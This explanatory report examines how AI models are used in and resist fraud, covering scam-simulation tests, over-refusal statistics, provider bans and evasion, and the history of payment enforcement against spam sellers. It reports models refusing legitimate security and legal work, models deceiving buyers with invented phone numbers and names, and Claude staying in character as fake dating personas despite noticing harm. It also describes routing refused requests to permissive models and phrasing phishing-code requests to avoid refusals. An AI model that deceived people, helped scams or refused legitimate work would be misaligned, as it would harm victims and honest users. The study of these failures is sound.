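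Refusal counts alone would be a poor guide to these results. Opus refused or warned in only seven conversations, but in 88 more it let the buyer pay on delivery, which prevents the theft but still allows the sale. GPT also did this, but only with the guarded buyer, and Sonnet did it mostly with that buyer. Squire therefore recommends scoring models by what happens to the other person's money.

The 61% figure does not predict how many real people would pay. The buyers were AI models instructed to act as if they wanted the furniture, and the exchange was openly a simulation. Because the same model played both roles, a high score may mean that it is persuasive as a seller or easily persuaded as a buyer. The test measures whether a model will go along with the scheme, and most models did.

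It is less clear how much this counts against them. Under the instructions, the seller had to discourage collection in person and accept only payment apps, which is suspicious. But honest people also charge for delivering free furniture. The scam is that the furniture never arrives, which the instructions did not mention. Grok's refusals would have been mistakes if the seller had been honest, and Squire did not test an honest seller for comparison.

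When the guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real, findable person, several models made up a name or phone number. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations and collected money in all 16. Squire found 472 conversations in which the model identified the scheme as a possible scam, mostly in its private reasoning, but the buyer still lost money in 133 of them. In one, Sonnet's reasoning classed the sale as legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no means of delivering any.

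Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. This is well below the ten cents per approach assumed in the earlier worked example, though a real scammer also has to pay for marketplace accounts and a way to receive the money.

Developers' own tests show better results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time when used directly through Anthropic's programming interface, and 99.5% of the time on the company's consumer site, which adds standing safety instructions. The difference could matter for fraud because companies that sell chat software to scammers connect through programming interfaces. However, these figures are averages over many subjects, with deliberately strict grading, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1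 and the preceding model came from questions about illegal drugs. The tests also exclude the extra filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its live products.

The system card's results are less encouraging for long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. An earlier review, in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could generally tell when requests were moving towards harm, even if each one looked reasonable. Both reviews are qualitative, and neither measures fraud specifically. They suggest that models can judge a conversation as a whole to some extent, but don't do so consistently.

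### Does the evidence conflict?

Mai and colleagues concluded that chatbots give fraudsters little help, while Gressel and colleagues concluded that existing safeguards fail. Both can be right, because the first team asked for criminal know-how and the second for friendly conversation. Refusals may therefore be better at withholding expertise than at withholding ordinary conversation.

That is roughly right, but the 2026 results suggest that models can resist fraud even in ordinary conversation if they see a stranger being asked for money on suspicious terms. Squire's sellers were also making ordinary conversation, yet Grok refused every time and Opus usually protected the buyer. Both could see the suspicious request, whereas a model translating a love letter does not. The typical buyer who paid did so by the third turn, so a model did not have to remember weeks of chat to see the risk. Llama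 Guard's results fit this explanation, since it caught the scams that openly demanded money.

A model will refuse a fraud request only if the harm is visible in what it receives and its developer has trained it to act on that harm. For most of a romance scam, the harm isn't visible. It is visible in many marketplace scams and phishing emails, and the large differences between models on these suggest that developers could do considerably better with methods they already have. Grok 4, an earlier model, was among the four that readily wrote phishing emails in Heiding and Lermen's test, whereas Grok 4.7 refused all of Squire's conversations. These results show that a developer's models need not stay permissive, though the tests are too different to prove that xAI improved its safeguards.

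Refusals should therefore raise a scammer's costs more for planning an unfamiliar scam than for running a familiar one. They barely affect the cost of translation, which is one of scam compounds' most common uses of AI. Where models differ this much in what they refuse, a fraudster who meets a refusal can try another commercial model before turning to an uncensored one.

### Wrongly refused requests

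Developers could make models refuse more requests, but many of the extra refusals would affect honest users. Suppose a million people ask for help with a romantic message and 1,000 of them are scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would block 900 scammers and 9,990 honest people, or about 11 honest people for every scammer. These numbers are invented, but when nearly all users are honest, even a filter with a small error rate can block more honest people than scammers.

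The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from student teams in a competition to defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of them overall, including 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, two of the most urgent tasks in the competition. They refused no requests to analyse system logs, presumably because log analysis rarely sounds like an attack.

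Models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student stated a legitimate role, such as membership of the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Students may explain themselves more often when the task is sensitive, which could account for part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the explanations from those requests and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with deception because attackers often make them.

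The same thing happens in criminal law. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) covers four small open-weight models of the kind that courts run on their own computers to keep case files confidential. Telling the model it was working in a legal role raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20, with large differences between English, French and German. Neither study tested bank fraud teams or police fraud investigators. But their work is similar, since they have to read scam scripts, ask how a scheme works and write realistic examples for training. They would probably face the same refusals, especially if they explain why they are asking.

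These rates may not apply to current commercial models. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and counted vague or generic answers as refusals. In Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on the consumer site. Models therefore seem able to refuse most openly harmful requests without turning away many honest users.

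In cybersecurity, though, the trade-off persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The company says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. Such a margin is easier to justify for requests to write software that can break into computers than for requests to write polite emails.

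Over-refusal could also increase fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own estimate, people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. The estimate does not show how many of those people would otherwise have paid. A worried person might paste in the same message that a scammer would ask the model to improve, so a filter that blocked the text itself would turn away both.

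Refusals also burden legitimate users more than criminals. A criminal who meets a refusal can move to an uncensored model, while a bank employee or a court clerk usually has to use the software their employer has approved. This is one reason some researchers argue that safety cannot be a property of the model alone.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose reducing these errors by judging a request on its technical content instead of the user's stated intentions, which a model cannot check. The criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how useful the answer is to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

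For fraud, that approach would give clear answers at the extremes. A model should refuse to build a tool for stealing bank login codes, because the tool contributes a lot to a crime and few honest people need one. It should write an affectionate message, since honest people ask for millions of them and the message contributes very little to a crime on its own. A developer that followed this reasoning would accept that refusals cannot stop most of the conversation in a romance scam, and would have to detect scammers from their account behaviour instead.

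## Account bans, open-weight models and criminal AI sellers

A model has no reason to refuse to write an affectionate message, but the user's account may also contain a list of victims and the amount to take from each. An AI provider that reviews the whole account can catch a scam that its model would help with message by message, and can then ban the account. The ban's effect depends on how quickly the scammer can open another account or switch to another model.

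### How providers find scammers

Providers link accounts that share internet connections, devices or payment cards, or that give the chatbot the same instructions. Scam centres also reveal themselves by using chatbots for office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places and to manage its finances. Some staff asked about the penalties for online scamming. In a Cambodian network that OpenAI banned later, one user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

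Other leads come from outside the AI company. One Cambodian operation that texted US phone numbers in bulk happened to text an OpenAI investigator. It invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts posed as an investment expert and a circle of investors. To a victim, these would look like different people chatting, but the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see that one user was writing every part.

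After banning an account, the provider can send other companies "indicators", such as web domains and internet addresses, to look for in their own records. OpenAI and Meta have each shared information that helped the other investigate.

Providers can also make new accounts harder to open. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI limited how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card from about 2 November 2026. Identity checks would go further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that providers will have to verify users' identities before giving them advanced help with biology. Such checks are harder to apply to fraud because scammers mostly need ordinary writing and translation, so a provider would have to check nearly everyone. Scam operators could also presumably open chatbot accounts with the identity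 papers they already buy for social media profiles.

Investigators can only link conversations that the provider has kept. Some business services retain no data. Anthropic found that a platform supplying Claude to researchers in blocked countries had used one of these services to hide the researchers' requests.

### What three banned operations used AI for

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a scam that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show these on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram.

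On Telegram, a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each man to complete "missions", each requiring a larger payment by bank transfer or digital wallet. The scammers called the final payment "the kill" and had ChatGPT produce daily reports estimating each target's kill value. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

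OpenAI found another Cambodian network through a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places it in or near Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to translate conversations and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed indicators to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to stop the users from returning. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, but the total amount it took is unknown.

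Anthropic's largest fraud case involved a Chinese app studio with more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its matches as human, but about three in four were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

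The studio hired real people for the video calls and social media follows that Claude could not handle. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and gave no sign that users were charged or told their matches were human. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

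This comes closer to a fully automated romance scam than anything the compound insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. AI handled most of the conversation, and the app collected the money without a senior scammer asking for it. But the app charged for chat, which is easier to automate than persuading someone to hand over their savings.

### What happens after a ban

These case studies end with the ban, so they do not show how long each group stopped operating. OpenAI reports that large scam centres often try to restart and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. When WhatsApp banned one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers drafted messages telling targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

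Evidence on how quickly banned users return comes from cases other than fraud. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform that had been supplying Claude to researchers in blocked countries. Its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for its own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

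A large company can presumably replace accounts more easily than a typical scam gang. But the dating-app studio also bought its access through Chinese resellers, which supply and rotate accounts for their customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that registers accounts automatically and combines many of them behind one connection. A scammer who uses such a service may not notice when a provider bans one of the accounts.

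A rough calculation suggests that a short interruption might cost a scam operation little. Scams with visible payments to AI vendors earn a median of $4,838 a day, according to Chainalysis. If a ban deprived such an operation of AI for two days and halved its revenue during that time, it would lose about $4,800, plus the price of new accounts. Even if this happened every month, the operation would lose only about 3% of its revenue.

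Sharing the indicators with other companies may disrupt a scam more than the ban does. A scammer can open another chatbot account and continue the same conversation, but if WhatsApp also removes the account the victim was talking to, the scammer has to find the victim again. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of how the dating apps evaded app-store review. Removing the apps would cut the studio off from its customers, whichever model wrote the messages.

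### Bans are counted, prevented losses are not

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation and counts accounts rather than people, and one determined customer can use thousands of accounts. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more abuse or cheaper throwaway accounts.

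To estimate the losses a ban prevented, someone would need to compare the scam's income before and after the ban with the income of similar scams whose AI accounts stayed open. AI companies rarely have this information. OpenAI's figures for Date Bait come from the scammers' messages, and workers may exaggerate their results to please supervisors. A bank could see payments into the scammers' bank accounts, and a blockchain-analysis firm could see payments into their crypto wallets. If an AI company shared the dates of its bans with these firms, they could estimate the losses prevented.

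Bans can also affect honest users. On 8 November 2026, many people complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. They included subscribers paying $200 a month, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. 机器之心 found that many of the complaints concerned shared or resold accounts, but some users said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the closures when that report appeared, and the report does not link them specifically to fraud. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

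A mistaken ban probably harms an honest user more than a correct ban harms a professional scammer. The scammer expects to lose accounts and keeps spares, while an honest user usually has only one account, which may contain months of work.

### Switching to another model

Many offenders already use several models. OpenAI noted the trend in October 2025, and the dating-app studio used models from three providers for different jobs. The banned research platform automatically sent requests to a more permissive competitor if Claude would refuse them. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Refusals by one model barely hinder people who have software like this.

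Offenders sometimes carry on without the model that refused them. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model declined. According to OpenAI, the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports also described using locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones, in such operations. This case involved propaganda rather than fraud, but it shows that a refusal may achieve little against a group with staff and access to other models.

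Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor and ban customers. Scammers avoid this control only if they run the model on their own machines, where there is no account to ban. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to write a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model, so it kept working.

Most fraud probably does not need the best models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. The agent in the WhatsApp trial ran on models that are now well over a year old, and the fraud cases in Anthropic's report did not involve its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Better models may matter more for the last stage of a romance scam, but there is little evidence about how well any model handles it.

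In the AI Security Institute's tests, uncensored models gave ready-to-use answers more than a fifth of the time. These models seem most useful to beginners who openly ask for criminal help, since ordinary models already do the polishing and translation that workers in scam compounds want.

Scammers probably still use ChatGPT despite these alternatives because it is convenient. A subscription works immediately on any phone, while running a model for hundreds of staff takes hardware and someone to maintain it. Managers in the compounds also distrusted Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. Providers therefore still see a lot of fraud and pass leads to WhatsApp and the police. If much tougher enforcement made bans a serious nuisance, more groups would have reason to set up their own models, and providers might lose those leads.

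Developers can also use hosted models to improve the open-weight models that banned scammers turn to. Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen, a family that includes popular open-weight models, on reasoning copied from Claude. Copying a model's abilities in this way does not copy its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but if its claim is right, catching the accounts used for copying could slow the progress of these open-weight models.

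### What criminal AI sellers offer

A scammer who cannot set up a model can buy an AI service from someone who can. Some of these sellers are customers of ordinary AI companies. Xanthorox was marketed as a private AI built for malware and phishing, but Security Affairs, a computer-security news site, reports that it was really a combination of commercial and open-source tools. In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that used AI to write dating-app messages for scammers. An AI company that bans such a seller can interrupt service to all of the seller's customers at once, at least until the seller switches to another model.

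Providers have fewer options against voice cloners and face-swap programs. Chinese vendors sell them on Telegram alongside language models, often through guarantee marketplaces. If the program runs on the buyer's computer, no AI company can see or end the video call. The remaining ways to intervene are to remove the seller's advertisements, block payment to the seller, or detect the fake face or voice during the call.

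Other sellers teach customers to use a mainstream model. Outsider, a Chinese phishing kit, rented for $88 a week or $200 a month and included more than 290 templates imitating trusted companies, according to The Hacker News (2026). It came with instructions for asking Gemini, Google's model, or another AI tool for the code of a "gift redemption page". The buyer then pasted the code into Outsider, which turned the page into one that stole card numbers and passwords. The request to the model looked like ordinary web design, so it contained little that would trigger a refusal.

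Google sued Outsider's operators in June 2026 and worked with the FBI and three US phone carriers to disrupt the service. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* puts losses in the millions, while CyberScoop reports an FBI estimate of $1.9 billion since July 2023. The FBI also counted about 3.87 million stolen cards, or roughly $490 per card, which suggests that it assumed a loss for each card rather than adding up known thefts. Neither estimate shows how much of the loss was due to AI, and the kit was already operating with ready-made templates.

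### Do scams that buy AI make more money?

Burns Koven of Chainalysis told a US Senate committee in January 2026 that scams with visible blockchain payments to AI vendors took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. The AI-linked scams also had nine times the daily transfers, and she concludes from this that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once.

But larger gangs can afford more tools of every kind, and that alone could produce almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found. In an invented example, 100 large gangs take $5 million each, 900 small ones take $500,000 each, and AI has no effect on anyone's income. If 60% of the large gangs and 5% of the small ones buy AI, the buyers average about $3.1 million and the other gangs about $700,000.

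The same testimony gives good reason to suspect that the size of the scam operation matters. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Outsider cost $88 a week, and if a kit at that price could multiply a scammer's income by 688, almost every scammer would use one. It is much more likely that most buyers already ran large operations. The average payment to kit users was only four times larger, so nearly all of the difference came from the number of payments, which is what we would expect if Chainalysis were comparing large organisations with small ones.

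Chainalysis cannot see AI purchases made through ordinary payment channels, so its "other" scams include an unknown number that use AI, perhaps most of them, given how widely compound workers use ChatGPT. The figures may therefore compare customers of specialist Telegram vendors with scammers who use a standard chatbot. If so, they are weak evidence of AI's effect on fraud in general, which could be larger or smaller than the gap between the two groups.

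Chainalysis could learn more by following the same scams before and after their first visible AI purchase, but a gang might buy AI because it was already expanding. The sudden closure of an AI seller would be a better test, because all its customers would lose the tool at once for reasons unrelated to their own growth. If their income then fell relative to similar scams, the tool had probably been helping.

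### Sellers also need to be paid

Like a scammer, someone who sells AI tools to criminals has to collect money from strangers. The payments that let Chainalysis identify a scam's AI purchases also lead investigators to the seller. The seller has to give every customer a payment address, including undercover police. If the payment is in a stablecoin, the issuer can often freeze it.

Investigators used this weakness against Outsider. They confiscated about $100,000 in USDT, a dollar stablecoin, from its payment wallets, and the Telegram bot that sold its licences went offline. The money equals about 500 monthly licences at $200 each, a real loss for a small software business, although its customers had stolen far more. The authorities also seized the domains of Outsider's main servers and thousands of phishing sites, so the effect of confiscating the money alone is unclear.

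A new payment address costs almost nothing, which limits what one seizure can achieve. Repeated freezes would hurt a seller more, because customers might stop trusting it with their money. Information about the customers may be more useful than the funds, because the customers are the ones who send the texts and steal the card numbers. The FBI used an Outsider Telegram bot to gather details about people who had bought the kit.

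Ordinary AI companies can use payment controls as well, since scammers have to pay for their subscriptions. Anthropic says the resellers behind large account networks use stolen cards and virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card. OpenAI's limit on accounts per card would force such a reseller to obtain more cards. The cost of doing so depends less on OpenAI than on how many virtual cards the issuers will give one customer.

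## How cutting off card payments damaged the spam trade

The best-documented attempt to stop an online criminal trade through its payments began in 2011, when brand owners started using Visa's rules against shops that advertised through spam. The owners wanted acquiring banks to close the shops' card-processing accounts, known as merchant accounts. The shops sold unlicensed medicines, pirated software and imitation watches. Most customers received what they had ordered, so this was not fraud in the ordinary sense. But like many fraudsters, the sellers had to collect money from strangers through banks that mostly did not want their business.

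### How the spam business worked

By about 2010, most people who sent spam worked on commission, advertising shops run by sales organisations called affiliate programmes. These affiliates attracted customers, often by sending email through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The programme designed the website, took the payment and had a supplier ship the goods. Affiliates typically kept 30% to 40% of each medicine sale. If a programme closed, its affiliates could advertise for another, but the programme could not stay in business without a bank to process its card payments.

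Levchenko and colleagues followed one sale from start to finish. In October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an email with a picture of pills and a link. The link opened a shop called Pharmacy Express on a server in Brazil, under a domain name registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. The checkout page ran on a server in Turkey. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, collected the card payment, and the order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

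The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam to find out how many other shops used the same suppliers. They traced more than a third of the addresses to 45 affiliate programmes and store brands, then tried to buy something from the main ones. Card issuers authorised 76 of the 120 attempted orders, and the payment records showed that only 13 banks had handled those 76. One of these banks, Azerigazbank, served the programmes behind more than 60% of the spam.

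The figure of over 95% of goods handled by three banks is also weighted by spam, not sales, so a programme that advertised heavily and sold little would count for too much. The estimate assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions. Even so, spammers had thousands of hosting companies to choose from, and nothing in the data suggests a comparable choice of banks. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but almost always to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

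### Replacing a domain name, a server and a merchant account

A merchant account took longer to replace than a domain name or a server, and losing one also put money at risk.

| Resource | Price of a replacement | Time needed | What else the programme lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes | Customers who clicked the old link |
| Web server | From about $30 a month | Available on demand | Very little |
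| Merchant account | Set-up fees, then roughly 10% of sales | Days or weeks | Sales in the meantime, and revenue the bank had held back |

Banks hold back some of a merchant's revenue to cover refunds in case the merchant disappears. For high-risk merchants, processors commonly withheld 10% of sales for up to 180 days. If the bank closed the account after a complaint, the merchant could lose all the withheld money.

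In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues worked out what such costs meant for three large pharmacy programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. The programmes' owners had fallen out, and someone had hacked and leaked their records, which covered more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had earlier placed test orders with all three programmes, and every order appeared in the leaked databases, which is good evidence that the records were genuine.

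GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owner, together took in $67.7 million in 2009. With 10% of this revenue held back for 180 days, their processors would have been holding about $3.3 million at any time. Chat logs show that the operators routinely assumed they might never receive this money.

RX-Promotion's accounts for seven months of 2010 show how little it spent on the resources that defenders usually attacked. Domain names cost 1.5% of revenue, even though spam filters kept forcing the programme to buy new ones, and servers cost 0.8%. Card processing cost 13.2%, and the owners' profit was 16.3%. When RX-Promotion lost its processing for controlled drugs, it lost revenue while paying large fines and higher average commissions. It made a loss in at least one month.

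A programme could protect itself by keeping several accounts, but that was difficult. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment providers over the years, and almost half of them never handled a significant volume of payments.

### What happened after complaints to Visa

Card networks forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. The security news site Krebs on Security (2012) explains how a brand owner could enforce this rule without going to court. The brand owner bought something from a shop, and the card record identified the merchant account that received the money. The brand owner then complained to Visa, which passed the complaint to the bank that provided the account. If the bank neither contested the complaint nor stopped the sales, it faced rising fines and could eventually lose the right to provide merchant accounts.

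Visa tightened these rules in June 2011. It classified online pharmacies as "high risk", along with gambling and some kinds of direct marketing, required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, and raised its fines. A manager of one pharmacy programme wrote on a Russian-language forum that fines of $25,000 per domain for selling branded drugs began in November 2011, and that every sizeable programme had since paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. His account is anonymous, but the fines plausibly hurt the programmes. Levchenko and colleagues had counted more than 10,000 domains advertising RX-Promotion in three months, so a fine for each could turn domains from the cheapest part of the business into the most expensive. About 50 such fines would have wiped out RX-Promotion's profit for the seven months in its leaked accounts.

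McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the effect of the complaints. The team, which included some of the earlier researchers, extended the test purchases from three months to two years and covered 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded. The successful orders went through 30 banks, compared with 13 in the first study, so more banks were willing to take this business than that study had shown. Five of the 30 handled only one or two orders each.

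From November 2011, brand owners made a series of complaints, and the researchers obtained details of about 170 of them. They could then compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that did not, although the complaints were not assigned at random. In all but a handful of cases, a programme stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint.

A programme called PharmCash was slower than most. It had one bank account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when the first complaints arrived in mid-November. Within two months it abandoned both and opened a new one at each bank. After a second round of complaints, it abandoned those too and moved to two Chinese banks.

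The researchers then checked, for every account that had gone out of use, how their next successful order from the same programme was paid for.

| Next successful order | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
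| None | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| All accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. Across both trades, 69% of accounts with complaints were followed by an order through another bank, compared with 45% of accounts without complaints. But most sellers found a bank that would take them. No successful order followed 21% of accounts with complaints, barely more than the 18% for accounts without them.

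Complaints seem to have done pharmacies little harm by this measure. Only 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts that drew complaints led to no further sale, a smaller share than among pharmacy accounts that drew none. For software, the share was twice as high among accounts with complaints as among those without. But only 16 software accounts drew complaints, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if complaints made no difference.

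The table probably understates what happened to software sellers, because it counts accounts instead of programmes. Suppose a programme replaces two lost accounts and then closes for good. The table would record two moves and one failure, even though the complaints had put the programme out of business. If every software programme had gone through two or three accounts before closing, the result would be close to the 38% that the researchers found.

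Other problems could bias the figures in either direction. An order might have failed because the shop recognised the researchers, not because it had lost its bank. The accounts without complaints had also gone out of use, perhaps because of too many refund demands or a bank worried about the account. In the month the software complaints began, a Latvian bank used by several software programmes was caught up in a banking crisis, which would have sent its customers looking for new accounts even without the complaints.

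### Why software sellers closed and pharmacies adapted

The evidence that complaints closed software programmes comes mainly from what the sellers told one another. In late November 2011, the operators of OEMPay told their affiliates that the programme's bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. One forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software), and reported a week later that all the software programmes had closed.

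That was an exaggeration. At least two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other owners had not organised to do so. A third programme took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's merchant account. Still, sellers had no reason to invent a crisis for their own affiliates, and the researchers' orders began to fail in large numbers at the same time.

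A single software manufacturer ran this campaign, complaining about every programme that sold its products and then about each new account those programmes opened. A bank or middleman that specialised in risky merchants could normally expect to earn fees for months before anything went wrong. With complaints now likely within weeks, the customer was no longer worth having. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, while persistent pursuit can lead them to give up.

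Nobody pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly. There were more of them, they made more money, and their operators were more sophisticated. The operators responded to the complaints in several ways.

Many programmes disguised what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's line of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, that share fell quickly. By the last two months of the study, about 70% of payments had the wrong code, such as those for cosmetics or groceries. Some programmes routed payments through another company's account. These arrangements broke the card networks' rules whatever the shop was selling, so a bank might close the account as soon as it noticed, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

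The pharmacies also tried to screen out test buyers, because an investigator could not identify the bank without a completed payment. Fourteen programmes telephoned new customers to check their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription, or refused cards from banks that investigators had used. These checks also turned away real customers. After one programme began to require photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some shops stopped accepting new customers. Repeat orders had made up about 30% of sales in earlier data, so these shops could expect to lose most of their revenue.

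Finally, some pharmacies replaced brand names with generic ones, selling "sildenafil citrate" instead of Viagra, so that the brand owner would have no grounds for a trademark complaint. But many American customers would not have recognised the generic name.

Sellers who lost card processing altogether tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, but did badly. Stefan Savage, a co-author of both studies of spam payments, wrote in a comment on the Krebs article that sales fell by an order of magnitude because American customers would not use unfamiliar payment methods. He also said that processing fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled. If RX-Promotion's fees had doubled and nothing else had changed, its profit would have fallen from 16% of revenue to about 3%.

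The pharmacy figures in the table therefore understate the damage. A programme that found another bank could still pay more for it, lose the money its old bank had held back, and turn away most new customers. In the same comments, Savage described two of the pharmacy programmes in the study, CashAdmin and RxCashCow, as basically shut down. He was assessing a method that his own team had proposed, but the complaints from affiliates and managers support his assessment.

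### How long the damage lasted

Pressure on merchant accounts became routine, and sellers routinely replaced the accounts they lost. By 2015, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group that handles complaints for brand owners, said it had helped close more than 4,900 payment accounts serving 200,000 websites, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). That is about 40 websites per account, so closing an account is more efficient than removing websites one at a time. But there would not have been thousands of accounts to close if sellers had been unable to replace them.

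Sellers of fake luxury goods came to rely on very large banks. Damon McCoy, lead author of *Priceless*, later bought 300 counterfeit items online for a group of luxury brands. Three state-owned Chinese banks handled 97% of the payments, Simonite (2016) reports in *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks*. The banks closed accounts when Visa passed on complaints, according to the public radio station WUSF (2016). But Visa would presumably find it harder to threaten them with expulsion than to threaten a small bank in Azerbaijan.

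A new kind of supplier also appeared. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy (2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators", middlemen who keep card processing available to counterfeit shops despite the complaints, and considers them essential to the shops' continued profits. Their fees are a lasting cost of the complaints, but a shop no longer has to find a willing bank by itself.

Levchenko and colleagues had proposed a faster method, in which the banks that issue cards to American consumers could refuse certain kinds of online payment to the few banks that served spammers, as they already did for some gambling payments. Issuers could update their list of these banks within days, sooner than a seller could open a new account. The method was also practical because a small number of issuers accounted for a large share of cards. Krebs (2011), in *Banks Hold Key to Killing Rogue Pharmacies*,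 reports research showing that the seven largest issuers' cards paid for more than half of sales at the biggest rogue pharmacy. But the method relied on the codes that show what a merchant sells to separate medicines from a bank's honest business, and pharmacies soon stopped using the right codes. Issuers would then have had to block the bank's honest merchants as well.

The complaints process had drawbacks for honest people, though the studies did not measure them. A retired American in the Philippines commented under the Krebs article that he bought blood-pressure drugs from online pharmacies because the local alternatives cost about twice as much. Small lawful firms in a high-risk category would also have found fewer banks willing to serve them. Brand owners paid for the investigations, which cost a few tens of dollars per test purchase plus staff time. They had no reason to pursue sellers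 who harmed the public without using a brand.

### Frauds that still need a merchant account

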